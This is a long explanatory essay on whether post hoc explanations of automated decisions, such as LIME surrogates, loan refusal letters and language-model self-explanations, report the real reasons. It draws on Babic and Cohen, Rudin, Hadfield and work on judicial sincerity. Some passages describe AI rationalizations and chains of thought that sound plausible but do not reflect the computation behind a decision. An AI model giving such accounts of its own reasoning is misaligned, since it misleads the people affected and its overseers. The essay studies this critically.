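# Whether post hoc explanations of automated decisions give the real reasons

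## Real reasons, plausible reasons and the automated decision

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output produced after the output, either by a separate method or by the model itself. Lenders, hospitals and public agencies use computer models to score loan applications, place patients on waiting lists and screen claims. When a result goes against people, they often want to know why, and a post hoc explanation is one way to answer them. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers disagree about what these explanations are worth. Some think they report what produced the decision, while others think they fit the decision but may have nothing to do with how it was made.

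Lending is the usual example. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe an applicant, Steve, whom a black-box model turns down for a loan. People cannot follow how a black-box model gets from input to output, either because it is too complex or because its developer keeps it secret. An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to see how each input contributes to the output. Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, cite a linear formula with a few variables and a decision tree with two or three branching rules as clear cases. Suppose the lender sends Steve a letter saying that it
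turned him down because his debts are high for his income and he has held his job for less than a year.

A scoring model, an explanation program and a lender all contributed to that letter. The scoring model used Steve's data to give him a score on the wrong side of a cut-off. The explanation program ran afterwards. In the version that Babic and colleagues describe, it builds a surrogate model, a simple model fitted to imitate a black-box model, often only near one case. The program picks a surrogate that would also have refused Steve, and uses the weights in that surrogate to word the explanation, "had your income been so many percent higher, you would have received the loan". Because the surrogate is fitted to the black box's scores rather than to actual repayment, it can imitate the scores closely even if they predict repayment badly. The lender, a company with employees and legal duties,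 then put its name to the result. Steve is the decision subject, the person whom the decision concerns, and he sees only the letter. Even if the score is sensible and the employee who signs the letter is honest, the letter can be false if the program misdescribes the model.

### Having a reason and acting for it

Asking whether the letter gives Steve the real reasons requires a distinction from the philosophy of action. A normative reason counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acted on it. A motivating reason is the one an agent in fact acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it. If the minister is corrupt and introduces it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks, her motivating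 reason is the company's profit, which does not count in favour of the tax. Babic and Cohen apply the distinction to lending, where a low credit score can be a legitimate ground for refusing a loan even if the lender actually refused it because of the applicant's race, which is not a legitimate ground.

Normative and motivating reasons often coincide. As the philosopher Derek Parfit put it, when people act for a normative reason that they have, it becomes their motivating reason. But people can have either kind without the other. In Parfit's example, someone who has not noticed that a canal is frozen has a reason not to jump into it, but this reason cannot motivate him because he does not know of it.

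Even someone who knows of a good reason for an action and does what it recommends may be acting for a different reason, as the American philosopher Donald Davidson showed in 1963. Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" treats having a reason as wanting something and believing that the action will serve it. Suppose a man wants to lose weight and believes that exercise will help, but goes to the gym and exercises only to meet a friend. He has a reason to exercise, but losing weight is not why he does it. Some philosophers of the time held that a reason explains an action simply by showing that it was reasonable, with no need to mention causes. Davidson replied that this leaves out the "because", and that the only workable account of the "because" is that the want and the belief caused the action. Babic and colleagues use the distinction between having a reason and acting for it without taking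 a side on causation, and for loan letters this weaker point is mostly enough.

A human loan officer who knows that Steve's debts are high and wants to avoid bad loans might still refuse him because of his accent. A letter citing his debts would then mention something true and relevant that she had in mind, but it would not give her reason for refusing him. Likewise, the fact that Steve's debts were among a model's inputs does not show that they lowered his score, and neither does the fact that heavy debts are a good reason to refuse a loan.

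The encyclopedia also distinguishes reasons that explain an action but neither favoured it nor motivated the agent. If the officer was tired and therefore careless, her tiredness helps explain the refusal, but she did not treat it as a reason to refuse. The weight of debt in a scoring model clearly helps explain the score, but it is disputed whether a model can have motivating reasons at all.

### What can be wrong with a letter

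People praise explanations for at least four things. An explanation is sincere if whoever gives it believes it states what actually produced the decision. It is faithful if it matches the process that produced the output, whatever the giver believes. It is plausible if its audience finds it convincing. A justification is an argument from normative reasons that the decision was acceptable, and it can succeed without describing how the decision was made. A letter from Steve's lender could have one of these qualities and lack another.

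Suppose first that the explanation program made a mistake. Steve's debts had little effect on his score, which was low because of the number of credit cards he had opened that spring. The employee who signs the letter has read the program's output and believes it, so she isn't lying to Steve, but the reason she gives him is false. He may spend a year paying off debts because he thinks this will get him the loan.

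Her colleague distrusts the program and never opens it. He writes "length of employment" on every refusal because applicants rarely argue with it. The model happened to mark Steve down for that, so his letter is insincere but true by luck. The same reason may be wrong for the next applicant, so an auditor who checked only Steve's letter would learn very little about how the office writes its letters.

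A letter can also be convincing but wrong. Steve knows he earns little, so he will accept "insufficient income" even if the model used a factor that is not on the lender's form and the employee ticked the closest one. Under US Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that ticks the closest factor on a sample form has not met its duty to give notice if it did not use that factor. The official interpretation from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", but does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

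A letter can also give the model's real reason when that reason is not an acceptable ground for the decision. Suppose the lender writes "gaps in employment record", the model really did use the gaps, and the employee checked. In November 2026, *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*, from the trade news site PYMNTS, reported a warning from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending. A record that looks neutral can stand in for a trait that a lender may not use to decide. If that happened to Steve, the fault is in the decision, and the accurate letter serves him better than one offering a respectable ground instead, because it gives him a chance to find the fault.

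Faithfulness alone does not make a good explanation either. In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) imagine a bank that tells an applicant only that the algorithm's output was "no". They grant that this may be a reason why the bank refused the loan, but they compare it to a parent's "because I said so". They think a practical explanation must address the purpose of the question and enable the hearer to act in a more informed way, but need only approximate the truth. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) goes further, arguing that explanations of black boxes mostly cannot meet the standard of truth that philosophers set for scientific explanation. Páez adds that an approximate model can still give people understanding, as idealized models do in the sciences.

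This makes faithfulness a matter of degree, which seems right. The CFPB thinks a list of more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, and a list of four leaves out most of a large model. A letter that simplifies how much Steve's debts counted is still an approximation, but one that cites his debts when the real reason was his credit cards is not an approximation in any useful sense.

Writers on AI often blur sincerity and faithfulness. Babic and Cohen call post hoc explanations "insincere-by-design", and a reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, repeats the adjective. They mean that the explanations do not give the actual grounds of the decision. Babic and Cohen add in a footnote that they chose the word because it is idiomatic, and that they do not wish to treat the algorithm as a person. The exact word is "unfaithful", because an explanation program,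 unlike the employee who signs a letter, has no beliefs to misreport. The two faults also call for different remedies. If the employee trusted an unfaithful program, more honesty from her would not correct the explanation, and she needs a better program or a model that does not require one.

### Two sources of explanations, and one system that aimed only to sound human

Post hoc explanations come from two main sources. Some come from a separate method that runs on the model from outside, such as the widely used program LIME, which fits a surrogate around a single case. Others come from language models, systems that generate text, when a user asks one to account for its own output. A language model asked why it ranked a job applicant last will write a paragraph of reasons. The same model produces the ranking and the explanation, but it generates the explanation as it generates any other text,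 which does not guarantee that the reasons match the computation behind the ranking. Many language models also write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text is not post hoc in its timing, but it may still not be what determined the answer.

Any of these explanations may turn out to be a rationalization, a rationale fitted to a decision already made and presented as if it had led to that decision. (Davidson used the word neutrally, for any explanation that gives an agent's reason.) In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) proposed "AI rationalization", a method that explains a machine's behaviour "as if a human had performed the behavior". They wrote that the explanations need not reflect the machine's true decision-making process. They argued that people do not always have conscious access to their own reasons and make up plausible ones when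 pressed, and that listeners accept these as some insight into the speaker's mind.

Their test case was *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog must cross a busy road and a river. Twelve people thought aloud while playing it, and the researchers collected 225 moves, each paired with the player's remark about it. They used these to write a grammar that could produce many similar remarks, and trained a neural network to translate a game situation into a sentence. The network received the move and the map before and after it, but not the values the game-playing program had used to choose the move. On three maps, its sentences matched the right rule of the grammar between 69 and 80 percent of the time, against 17 to 20 percent for a baseline that always picked the most common rule. These scores measure how well the network reproduced what a human player might say about a move, and they would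 be the same if the program had chosen the same moves for completely different reasons.

The researchers then asked 53 people to imagine they were sheltering in a dome while robots fetched their food. Participants watched videos of three robots that behaved identically. One gave humanlike rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numerical values. Participants most often ranked the rationalizing robot first and the numerical robot last, and the differences were statistically significant. One participant said the rationalizing robot "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

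The study was small and the stakes were imaginary, but the robots all behaved the same way, so the ratings could only reflect how they expressed themselves. The robot people liked least was arguably the one whose output was closest to the underlying computation, so an audience's satisfaction is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged this trade-off. They left for later work the question of how inaccurate a rationalization could become before people lost confidence in it. They also wrote that users who needed more accuracy might need other kinds of explanation as well, whereas Steve's letter contains no comparable warning.

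### The question and four answers

Are the reasons given in a post hoc explanation the ones that produced the automated decision, or only ones that could have produced it? Does the difference matter to the people accountable for the decision?

Babic and Cohen argue that the prevailing post hoc methods often fail to give the actual reasons because of how they work, and that institutions should use interpretable models where they can. In a later article with Savulescu, they argue that decision subjects are owed a justification from normative reasons, which a lender can give without knowing what went on inside the model. Defenders of post hoc explanation reply that a model's output depends on some factors and not on others, and that an explanation can state the model's reasons if it correctly identifies the factors the output depends on. The remaining view is that a model does not act for reasons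 at all, so an explanation has none to report.

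## The case that post hoc explanations are insincere by design

Babic and Cohen wrote their 2023 article while legislators were turning explanation into a legal duty. A Canadian bill introduced in 2022 would have made organisations give people, on request, "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen think the leading explanation methods cannot meet such a duty. The "bait" of their title is the promise of the actual reasons for a decision, and the "switch" is a rationale that a second program produces afterwards. In their view, people often cannot use such a rationale to plan, learn what led to the decision, or judge whether anyone deserves blame.

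Critics who consider post hoc explanations insincere by design share the aims of the people who build these methods. Both want users to understand a model and to trust it when it deserves trust, but the critics think the way the methods work undermines those aims. Their main example is LIME, though they extend the complaint to SHAP, a similar method that divides a prediction among the inputs.

### How LIME produces an explanation

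*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presented LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) as a way to explain any model's predictions without looking inside the model.

The program begins with the case to be explained and breaks it into recognisable parts, such as the words in an email or the patches of an image. It makes thousands of copies of the case with some parts left out at random, runs the black-box model on each copy and records the output. It then weights the copies by their proximity to the original, so that a copy missing one word counts for more than one missing half its words. It fits a surrogate, usually a sum in which each part has a coefficient, to the weighted results and reports the coefficients. If a model has predicted that a patient has flu, a doctor might see that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards the prediction and "no fatigue"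 counted against it.

In symbols, the explanation of a case x is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

where f is the black-box model and g is a candidate surrogate from a family of simple models, G. The proximity measure πₓ sets how much each altered copy counts. To get the loss L, the program takes the squared difference between f's output and g's output on each copy, multiplies it by the copy's weight and adds up the results, so L is large when g imitates f badly near x. The penalty Ω(g) rises with the complexity of g. "Argmin" means that the program picks the g with the smallest total. In their experiments, Ribeiro and colleagues made the penalty infinite for any surrogate with more than a fixed number of features, which amounts to a ban.

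Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics does not settle several choices in this formula. Squared differences are convenient, but a designer could use absolute differences instead. Designers must also decide how to measure complexity and how quickly a copy's weight should fall with distance. Babic and Cohen think G may be the hardest choice. LIME's designers used linear models, but a linear model with millions of features is no easier to read than a neural network. The same applicant can get different explanations if designers choose differently, or by chance, because the program samples at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

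Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that fidelity near one case does not imply fidelity elsewhere, and that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They also noted that the program can use its samples to estimate how well the explanation fits the model, and show that estimate to the user. A lender that passes on the coefficients without the estimate leaves out a caution that came with the method.

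### Two applicants under one rule

Suppose a lender uses a simple, secret rule. It gives each applicant points for income and points for savings, multiplies the two numbers and approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Applicant A has 2 points for income and 9 for savings, and Applicant B has 9 for income and 2 for savings. Both score 18, so the lender refuses them.

An explanation program can probe this rule near A without having access to it. Raising A's income by a tenth of a point lifts the score from 18 to 18.9, and lowering it by a tenth brings the score down to 17.1, so each point of income is worth 9 there. The same test on savings gives 18.2 and 17.8, so each point of savings is worth 2. The formula that fits these results is

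9 × income + 2 × savings − 18

| Case | Income | Savings | Lender's rule | A's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A today | 2 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| A with a higher income | 2.3 | 9 | 20.7 | 20.7 |
| A with a higher income and lower savings | 4 | 4 | 16 | 26 |
| B today | 9 | 2 | 18 | 67 |

The formula gives A the right score and some correct advice. If A's income rises to 2.3 and nothing else changes, the score will be 20.7 and A will get the loan. But the formula gives B a score of 67, far above the cut-off, and the lender refused B, so the formula cannot be the lender's rule.

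The lender's score minus the score from A's formula is always (income − 2) × (savings − 9), the change in A's income times the change in A's savings. The formula is therefore exact if A changes only one of the two. But if A spends five points of savings on a course that raises A's income to 4, the formula predicts a score of 26 and an easy approval, while the lender's rule gives 16, which is lower than before the course. A can't tell from the formula which plans it scores correctly.

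The explanation also depends on the choice of neighbourhood. Suppose the program receives only the lender's yes or no. The best score within a tenth of a point of A is 2.1 × 9.1 = 19.11, so the lender refuses every applicant in that neighbourhood, and the best-fitting line is flat, with both coefficients zero. A would conclude that neither income nor savings matters. The designer has to widen the neighbourhood to get any useful explanation, and has to judge how far.

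B's formula reverses A's coefficients, with 2 for income and 9 for savings. If they compare letters, they will find that A was told income counts for much more than savings, and B was told the reverse. Babic and Cohen treat this kind of disagreement as a sign of rationalization. In a 2026 article, Babic, Savulescu and colleagues make the same point about Steve and a second applicant, Stacey. Her coefficients would differ from his because a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere.

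Yet both letters describe the lender's rule accurately. Because the rule multiplies income by savings, an extra point of income is worth 9 to A, who has nine points of savings, and only 2 to B, who has two. Interpretable models also produce different reasons for different people. A lender using a small decision tree might refuse one applicant for heavy debts and the next for a short job history.

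Babic and Cohen also describe a judge who cites a lack of remorse when sentencing Black defendants harshly but never applies that standard to white ones. Comparing the judge's reasons across defendants exposes a hidden motive. The lender's letters to A and B differ just as much, but the lender is hiding only a multiplication. Differences between explanations are therefore a good reason to investigate but do not prove that anyone made the reasons up.

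A's coefficient even meets a standard that Babic and Cohen propose. They suggest that an algorithm's rough equivalent of a motivating reason is one that causally connects the model's inputs to its prediction. In their example, any change that lifts an applicant's combined score over a threshold leads to admission. Raising A's income to 2.3 leads to approval in the same sense, so A has a true part of the rule, though not all of it.

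### The law school

The main example in Babic and Cohen's article is an imaginary "MIT School of Law" that decides admissions by computer, using only an applicant's college grade average and score on the LSAT, the US law school admission test. They made up data for 150 students and fitted two models to it. A linear model misclassified nine students, while a small neural network, whose boundary could curve around the groups, misclassified six.

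A refused student could use the linear model to work out exactly which grades and scores would have got her in, but she could not do this with the network. The school therefore draws a straight line along part of the network's curve and offers her the line as an explanation. For students near the middle, with an LSAT score of about 165 and a grade average of about 3.6, the line and the curve almost coincide. At an LSAT score of 175, however, the line puts the required average at about 3.0, when the network requires at least 3.4. A student who relied on the line could raise her average to 3.2, reapply and be refused again.

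Babic and Cohen acknowledge that LIME would not give her that line, because it fits a new one for each applicant, but they think this makes matters worse. They describe a student with an LSAT score of 170 whom the network refused but whom the school would have admitted under the first line. To explain her refusal, the school has to draw a second line, under which it should have admitted some applicants with lower LSAT scores and higher grades whom the network had also refused. Neither line gives the right result for everyone, so if the students talk to each other, at least one will discover that the school did not apply her "rule" to the others.

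The students are in the same situation as A and B, and a line drawn at a student's own position can be accurate for small changes from that position. A was less than a quarter of a point of income away from approval, but refused applicants often need to make large changes. An applicant far from the boundary may leave the region where her line is accurate before she reaches it, so the applicants who need to change the most have the least reason to rely on their lines.

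### The rejected date and the parole clerk

Babic and Cohen use stories about people to argue that post hoc explanations are insincere as well as inexact. In one, a man's date turns him down, citing a rule against dating men under six feet tall. A month later he learns that the same person is in a serious relationship with a man who is five foot eight. He feels deceived, because if height had been the reason, it would have ruled out the other man too.

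Babic and Cohen's parole story is closer to what they think LIME does. A judge denies a defendant parole, and the defendant asks the judge's clerk why. The clerk doesn't know, but looks through that morning's rulings for a pattern. Everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and this defendant had not, so the clerk gives the missing diploma as the reason. The clerk might also have noticed that all the successful prisoners had volunteered for a city clean-up, or that they were all wearing blue T-shirts. Babic and Cohen call this explanation "a kind of moral sedative". It may calm the defendant, and may also lead a campaign group to waste time challenging the judge's reliance on diplomas. They would prefer the clerk to admit not knowing the judge's reasons and to add that the decision is defensible on several grounds.

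The comparison is unfair to LIME in one respect, because the clerk only reviews the judge's past rulings, whereas LIME runs the model on new, altered cases. If the clerk could give the judge the same file with a diploma added and see whether the ruling changed, the clerk would learn something about what the ruling depended on. Similarly, if a model ignores T-shirts, changing the T-shirt will not change its output, and with enough samples the coefficient for T-shirts should come out close to zero. This is a reason to doubt Babic and Cohen's claim that an explanation algorithm cannot distinguish the diploma story from the T-shirt story.

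The clerk much more closely resembles a surrogate fitted to past decisions. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be non-linear and may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. A surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly while using different inputs, so a close match on past cases is weak evidence that the surrogate gives the model's real reasons.

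Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME does better. They ran it on simple models that used at most ten features for any prediction, so that they knew which features mattered, and LIME recovered more than 90 percent of those features. They also trained a deliberately bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label an animal a wolf if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 12 of the students mentioned snow as something the classifier might be using. Afterwards 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from ten to three.

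These were easy tests, with very simple models in one and a single glaring flaw in the other, so they do not show that LIME would find the reasons for a large credit model's decisions. They do show that a post hoc explanation can sometimes identify what a model used. That leaves Babic and Cohen with the weaker claim that such explanations *often* fail, which is frequently how they put it themselves.

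The charge of insincerity also needs someone who can be insincere. The man's date knew that height was not the reason. The clerk had no real belief about the judge's reasons but spoke as if he did. The explanation program has no beliefs, but the people who use it do. Babic and Cohen write that "we" give the surrogate's reasons while "pretending them to be the actual reasons", and a school or a lender can pretend. If the law school's staff know how LIME works and still send an applicant the line it fitted for her case as "our admissions formula", they are being insincere in the ordinary sense.

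Babic and Cohen themselves say a truthful school could tell the student that a linear approximation of its model suggests roughly this formula, and that this is the school's best simplifying guess and not the formula it used. Their objection is much weaker against a letter like that, but it still applies fully to a letter that presents a local approximation as the rule, even when the approximation is accurate. A's formula is exactly right about A's income, but a lender that called it "how we score applications" would be misleading A, who might then spend the savings.

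### Whether an explanation must guide action

Babic and Cohen think explanations are valuable largely because people can act on them. Suppose you are waiting at a cinema for your friend Dave, who is half an hour late. You ring his partner, Sidney, to help you decide whether to buy two tickets now, wait for a later showing or watch the film alone. Sidney says Dave *could* have a work emergency. That fits the facts, but so would heavy traffic or an illness in the family, and you would do something different in each case.

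In Babic and Cohen's story of two navy pilots, one gives a false reason that sounds good. Maverick flies in front, and Goose follows and has to predict when Maverick will slow down. Maverick slows because of thick cloud but says it was because the distance between the planes had grown too large. Either would be a sensible reason, but the next time they meet thick cloud, Goose won't expect Maverick to slow down, so he will keep his speed and they may crash. Babic and Cohen conclude that Goose needs Maverick's motivating reason, and that a merely acceptable one is no use to him.

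Goose needs to know how Maverick's behaviour depends on the conditions, and an approximate explanation can contain some of that information. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) makes this reply in the case of doctors. It cites a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin in which post hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change with its inputs. The paper argues that a doctor who can make such predictions has some causal understanding of the model and can better judge how much weight to give its output.

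But Hatherley and colleagues concede a large part of Babic and Cohen's argument. In a footnote, they imagine a manager who says he is rejecting a proposal for lack of money but is really worried about his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change his decision. Both sides therefore accept that advice is reliable only if the decision depends on the stated factor. They disagree about how often approximations correctly identify the factors a decision depends on, and this cannot be settled with stories about pilots.

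Some faithful explanations give people nothing to change, as when a hospital ranks a patient low because of his age. He can still use the reason to plan, for example by looking for a living donor, or to object that age should not count. Guidance also goes out of date. Babic and Cohen note that the law school's boundary will move when the school updates its model with new applicants, so even if the model is fully transparent, a student can learn precisely only what she would have needed this year.

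Rudin sees another problem with advice such as "if you had $1,000 less debt, you would have qualified". The smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person and may depend on facts outside the lender's database. Applicant A would qualify with either less than a quarter of a point more income or one more point of savings. The income change is numerically smaller, but someone on a fixed salary would probably find it easier to save.

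Usefulness is therefore a poor definition of a real reason, but checking whether an explanation's advice works is a good way to find errors in it. If people change the stated factor by the stated amount and the same model still rejects them, the explanation was wrong about the model.

### Blame

Babic and Cohen make their claim about blame more tentatively and leave its development to later work. They argue that blame depends on motives. A doctor who orders needless tests to increase his bills deserves blame even if one happens to reveal a rare tumour, and a doctor who operates on strong evidence of cancer deserves praise even if the tumour turns out to be benign. Suppose a program places a patient low in the queue for a kidney, and a post hoc explanation lists age and gender as important factors. Her family condemns the algorithm as sexist. If gender mattered only in the surrogate, they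 are angry about something that did not happen. Babic and Cohen make the same point about a credit-scoring algorithm that mistakenly refuses loans to women or people of colour at disproportionate rates. They say a post hoc explanation of the refusals would create "a blameworthy straw man", because its reasons would not be the actual ones.

Babic and Cohen are right that a false explanation can misdirect blame, but it is less clear what the family should be blaming. They deny in one footnote that they are treating the algorithm as a person, but in another they adopt the view, which Babic defended with the philosopher Zoë Johnson King, that people can properly feel resentment towards decision-making algorithms. The two footnotes may be compatible if resentment requires only that a system gives some people's interests less weight than others'. But then the comparison with the doctors doesn't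 help much, because those cases depend on what each doctor was trying to do.

The family could instead blame the hospital or the developer, but they would need to know what the staff knew and chose. A list of a model's weights doesn't include this, even when the model is interpretable. A faithful list would show that gender affected the decision, which would at least give the family the right question to ask.

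### Rudin's remedy

The alternative that Babic and Cohen recommend, using interpretable models from the start, comes from Rudin. Rudin argues that every explanation of a black-box model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the black box. If a surrogate agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases, it is wrong in the other 10 percent, and someone who receives a single explanation letter cannot tell which group her case is in. The Jotwell review of Babic and Cohen's article also says that the gap between explanation and model exists by definition. It adds that the problem remains with generative AI, since a user can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer but may have no good reason to trust the reply.

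A's formula was exact for any change in income alone, even though it was wrong in other cases. But A could not have known this without seeing the lender's rule, which is a good practical argument for publishing it. A and B could then test any plan by hand and see at once why their letters differed. The rule was a black box only because the lender kept it secret. Rudin says much the same of COMPAS, whose documentation suggests that people could follow the model if its owner released it.

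Other models are too complicated to follow even when they are public, and Rudin doubts that high-stakes decisions need them. One simpler model that Rudin describes predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin points out that if people mistype 1 percent of those entries, more than half of COMPAS surveys will contain an error.

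The evidence on lending is more relevant to Steve. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models performed as well as black-box models on the company's data, and one from Rudin's own team won a prize.

Rudin offers a general reason to expect such results, based on the Rashomon set, which contains all the models that predict about equally well from the same data. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough to understand. This argument shows only that such a model is plausible, and Rudin admits that it may be hard to find.

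Babic and Cohen answer this argument with a mathematical one by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best interpretable model may be less accurate than the best model overall. The two arguments are compatible, since the best interpretable model can never be more accurate than the best model overall but may often be equally or almost as accurate. In Babic and Cohen's invented law school, choosing the simple model meant three more mistakes among 150 students. Whether that loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on the decision.

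Rudin suggests a law that would forbid black-box models in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs as well. A weaker version would only require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Babic and Cohen reject a general ban, fearing it would hold back innovation. They would make interpretable models the default and ask anyone who wants a black box for evidence that it suits the task better. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy to get visible reasons, partly because they think machines can meet a stricter standard of sincerity than human judges can.

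Interpretable models are hardest to build for images and text, where a model may have millions of inputs and a single pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin describes image networks that identify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of training photographs, and that are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. By 2026, however, Babic and colleagues had concluded that interpretable models did not scale well enough for large general-purpose systems. They still favoured simple models for critical decisions, but where only a black box would work, they stopped looking for the motivating reasons behind its decisions and asked whether those decisions could be justified.

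## The case that a good justification is enough

Steve may care less about how the lender's model arrived at his score than about whether the lender was entitled to refuse him. Several lawyers and philosophers think the lender owes him an answer only to the second question. In their view, the lender has done its duty if it gives him acceptable grounds for the refusal, even if nobody can trace the model's computation.

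### The refused loan

Hadfield, a law professor, made this argument in *Explanation and justification* in 2021, when Canada was considering a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. Computer scientists first developed explanations for the experts who used their systems. In the 1970s, for example, doctors could query the reasoning of MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised them on treating bacterial infections, and reject its advice if a step looked wrong. The legal right, however, would belong to the people affected by the decisions, such as patients and borrowers. Hadfield thinks most of them have little interest in the mathematics of a model and want to know whether the decision was fair, followed the rules and rested on legitimate considerations.

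Hadfield's main example is a refused loan. The rules of the market allow a lender to turn people down if the risk of default and the cost of running the loan outweigh the interest it would earn. "We decided it wasn't profitable to lend to you" is therefore a valid justification. The lender may not refuse people for their race, their gender or the neighbourhood they live in. It also may not refuse someone because he didn't bribe the loan officer, because the officer staked his application in a poker game and lost, or because a random number generator did not pick him. She also imagines putting the officer in a brain scanner. The scan might correctly show that a certain brain region was instrumental in the refusal, but that would be neither a good nor a bad reason for it.

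Hadfield's standard is more demanding than Babic and Cohen's reading of it. They take her to mean that the bank may give any legitimate ground that fits the applicant's file, so it could cite a low credit score, a low income or a short work history without knowing which of them counted. But she also wants applicants to have some assurance that neither an illegitimate factor nor pure chance decided the outcome. The bank cannot give Steve that assurance just by finding a legitimate ground in his file. It has to know something about what caused the refusal, though perhaps only enough to rule out the forbidden causes. For example, it might be able to show that race made no difference, directly or through a proxy, without knowing how the model combined his income with his debts.

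### What a judge must believe

Legal scholars were arguing about this before anyone applied it to algorithms. Mathilde Cohen (2010), in *Sincerity and Reason-Giving*, asked when legal decision-makers may lie. As Babic and Cohen (a different Cohen) present her argument, an "internalist" reading of sincerity requires decision-makers to state the motives that moved them, while an "externalist" reading requires them to state grounds that really do justify the result. A loan officer who refuses Steve because of his accent and writes "high debts" fails the internalist test but may pass the externalist one.

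Mathilde Cohen thinks the law sometimes requires externalist sincerity but rarely the internalist kind. A ground can justify a ruling even if it played no part in the judge's thinking, so in many legal settings a false account of motives does not invalidate the ruling. But she says decision-makers must "sincerely believe that their decisions are justified by some normative reason" that they have identified. The employee who writes "length of employment" on every refusal because applicants rarely argue with it would not meet even this standard.

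Schwartzman (2008), in *Judicial Sincerity*, seems to take the opposite side, arguing that judges have a duty to believe the reasons they publish. Critics say that judges must sometimes be less than fully honest to protect the courts' standing, to get the public to obey a controversial ruling or to stay on good terms with colleagues. Schwartzman replies that courts use the force of the state, often on people who did not choose to come before them. This is legitimate only if judges have sufficient reasons for their rulings that the people subject to them could in principle understand and accept. Judges must publish those reasons so that people can assess them. Judges also make mistakes, and others can't test a judge's real argument if the published one is a substitute.

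Litigants seem to want reasons. Schwartzman cites Ruth Bader Ginsburg's account of her time on the federal appeals court in Washington, which offered parties an immediate decision if they would forgo a written opinion. Nobody accepted the offer in her nearly five years there.

Schwartzman's duty of sincerity allows a judge to omit some of his reasons. In Schwartzman's example, Judge J thinks that either of two legal reasons would be enough to decide a case. J prefers one, but his two colleagues accept only the other, so he writes the court's opinion on their ground and leaves the first out. Schwartzman counts the opinion as sincere because J believes that the published reason is sufficient. Full candour would require J to tell the public everything he thought relevant, which *Judicial Sincerity* treats as desirable but not as a condition of legitimate judging. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory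 of Judicial Candor*, similarly distinguishes avoiding statements one believes to be false or misleading from disclosing the psychological influences that may have affected one's decision.

Schwartzman and Mathilde Cohen therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both let a judge publish a reason that did not lead him to his decision, provided he believes it justifies the result. They ask for a sincere justification, which a judge can give while knowing that a sincere explanation of how he decided would be different. But if J wrote that his colleagues' reason had persuaded him, he would be saying something he did not believe, and Schwartzman would call that insincere.

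The same holds for Steve's letter. An employee who thinks heavy debts are enough to refuse anyone can honestly write "your debts are high enough to justify a refusal", whatever the model used, but she can honestly write "we refused you because of your debts" only if she also believes the debts were the actual reason. US lenders currently have to report the factors they actually scored, so a letter that gave only the justification would not meet that duty.

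True statements can also mislead. Schwartzman retells a story about St Athanasius, whose persecutors met him rowing on a river and asked where the traitor Athanasius was. "Not far away," he answered, and rowed on. A lender that lists Steve's debts under the heading "Reasons for our decision" may mislead him in much the same way, even if every figure is correct.

### The appeal court and the kidney queue

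Babic and colleagues give the fullest version of this view for automated decisions, using appeal courts as their model. In US federal courts, appeal judges usually accept the trial court's findings of fact and look for legal errors. They may suspect that a trial judge who used to be a prosecutor leans towards the police, but they review the reasons in her opinion and do not investigate her motives. Different legal arguments can support the same ruling, and the judge herself may not know what moved her. Babic and colleagues conclude that whether the decision is justified matters much more than why the judge made it.

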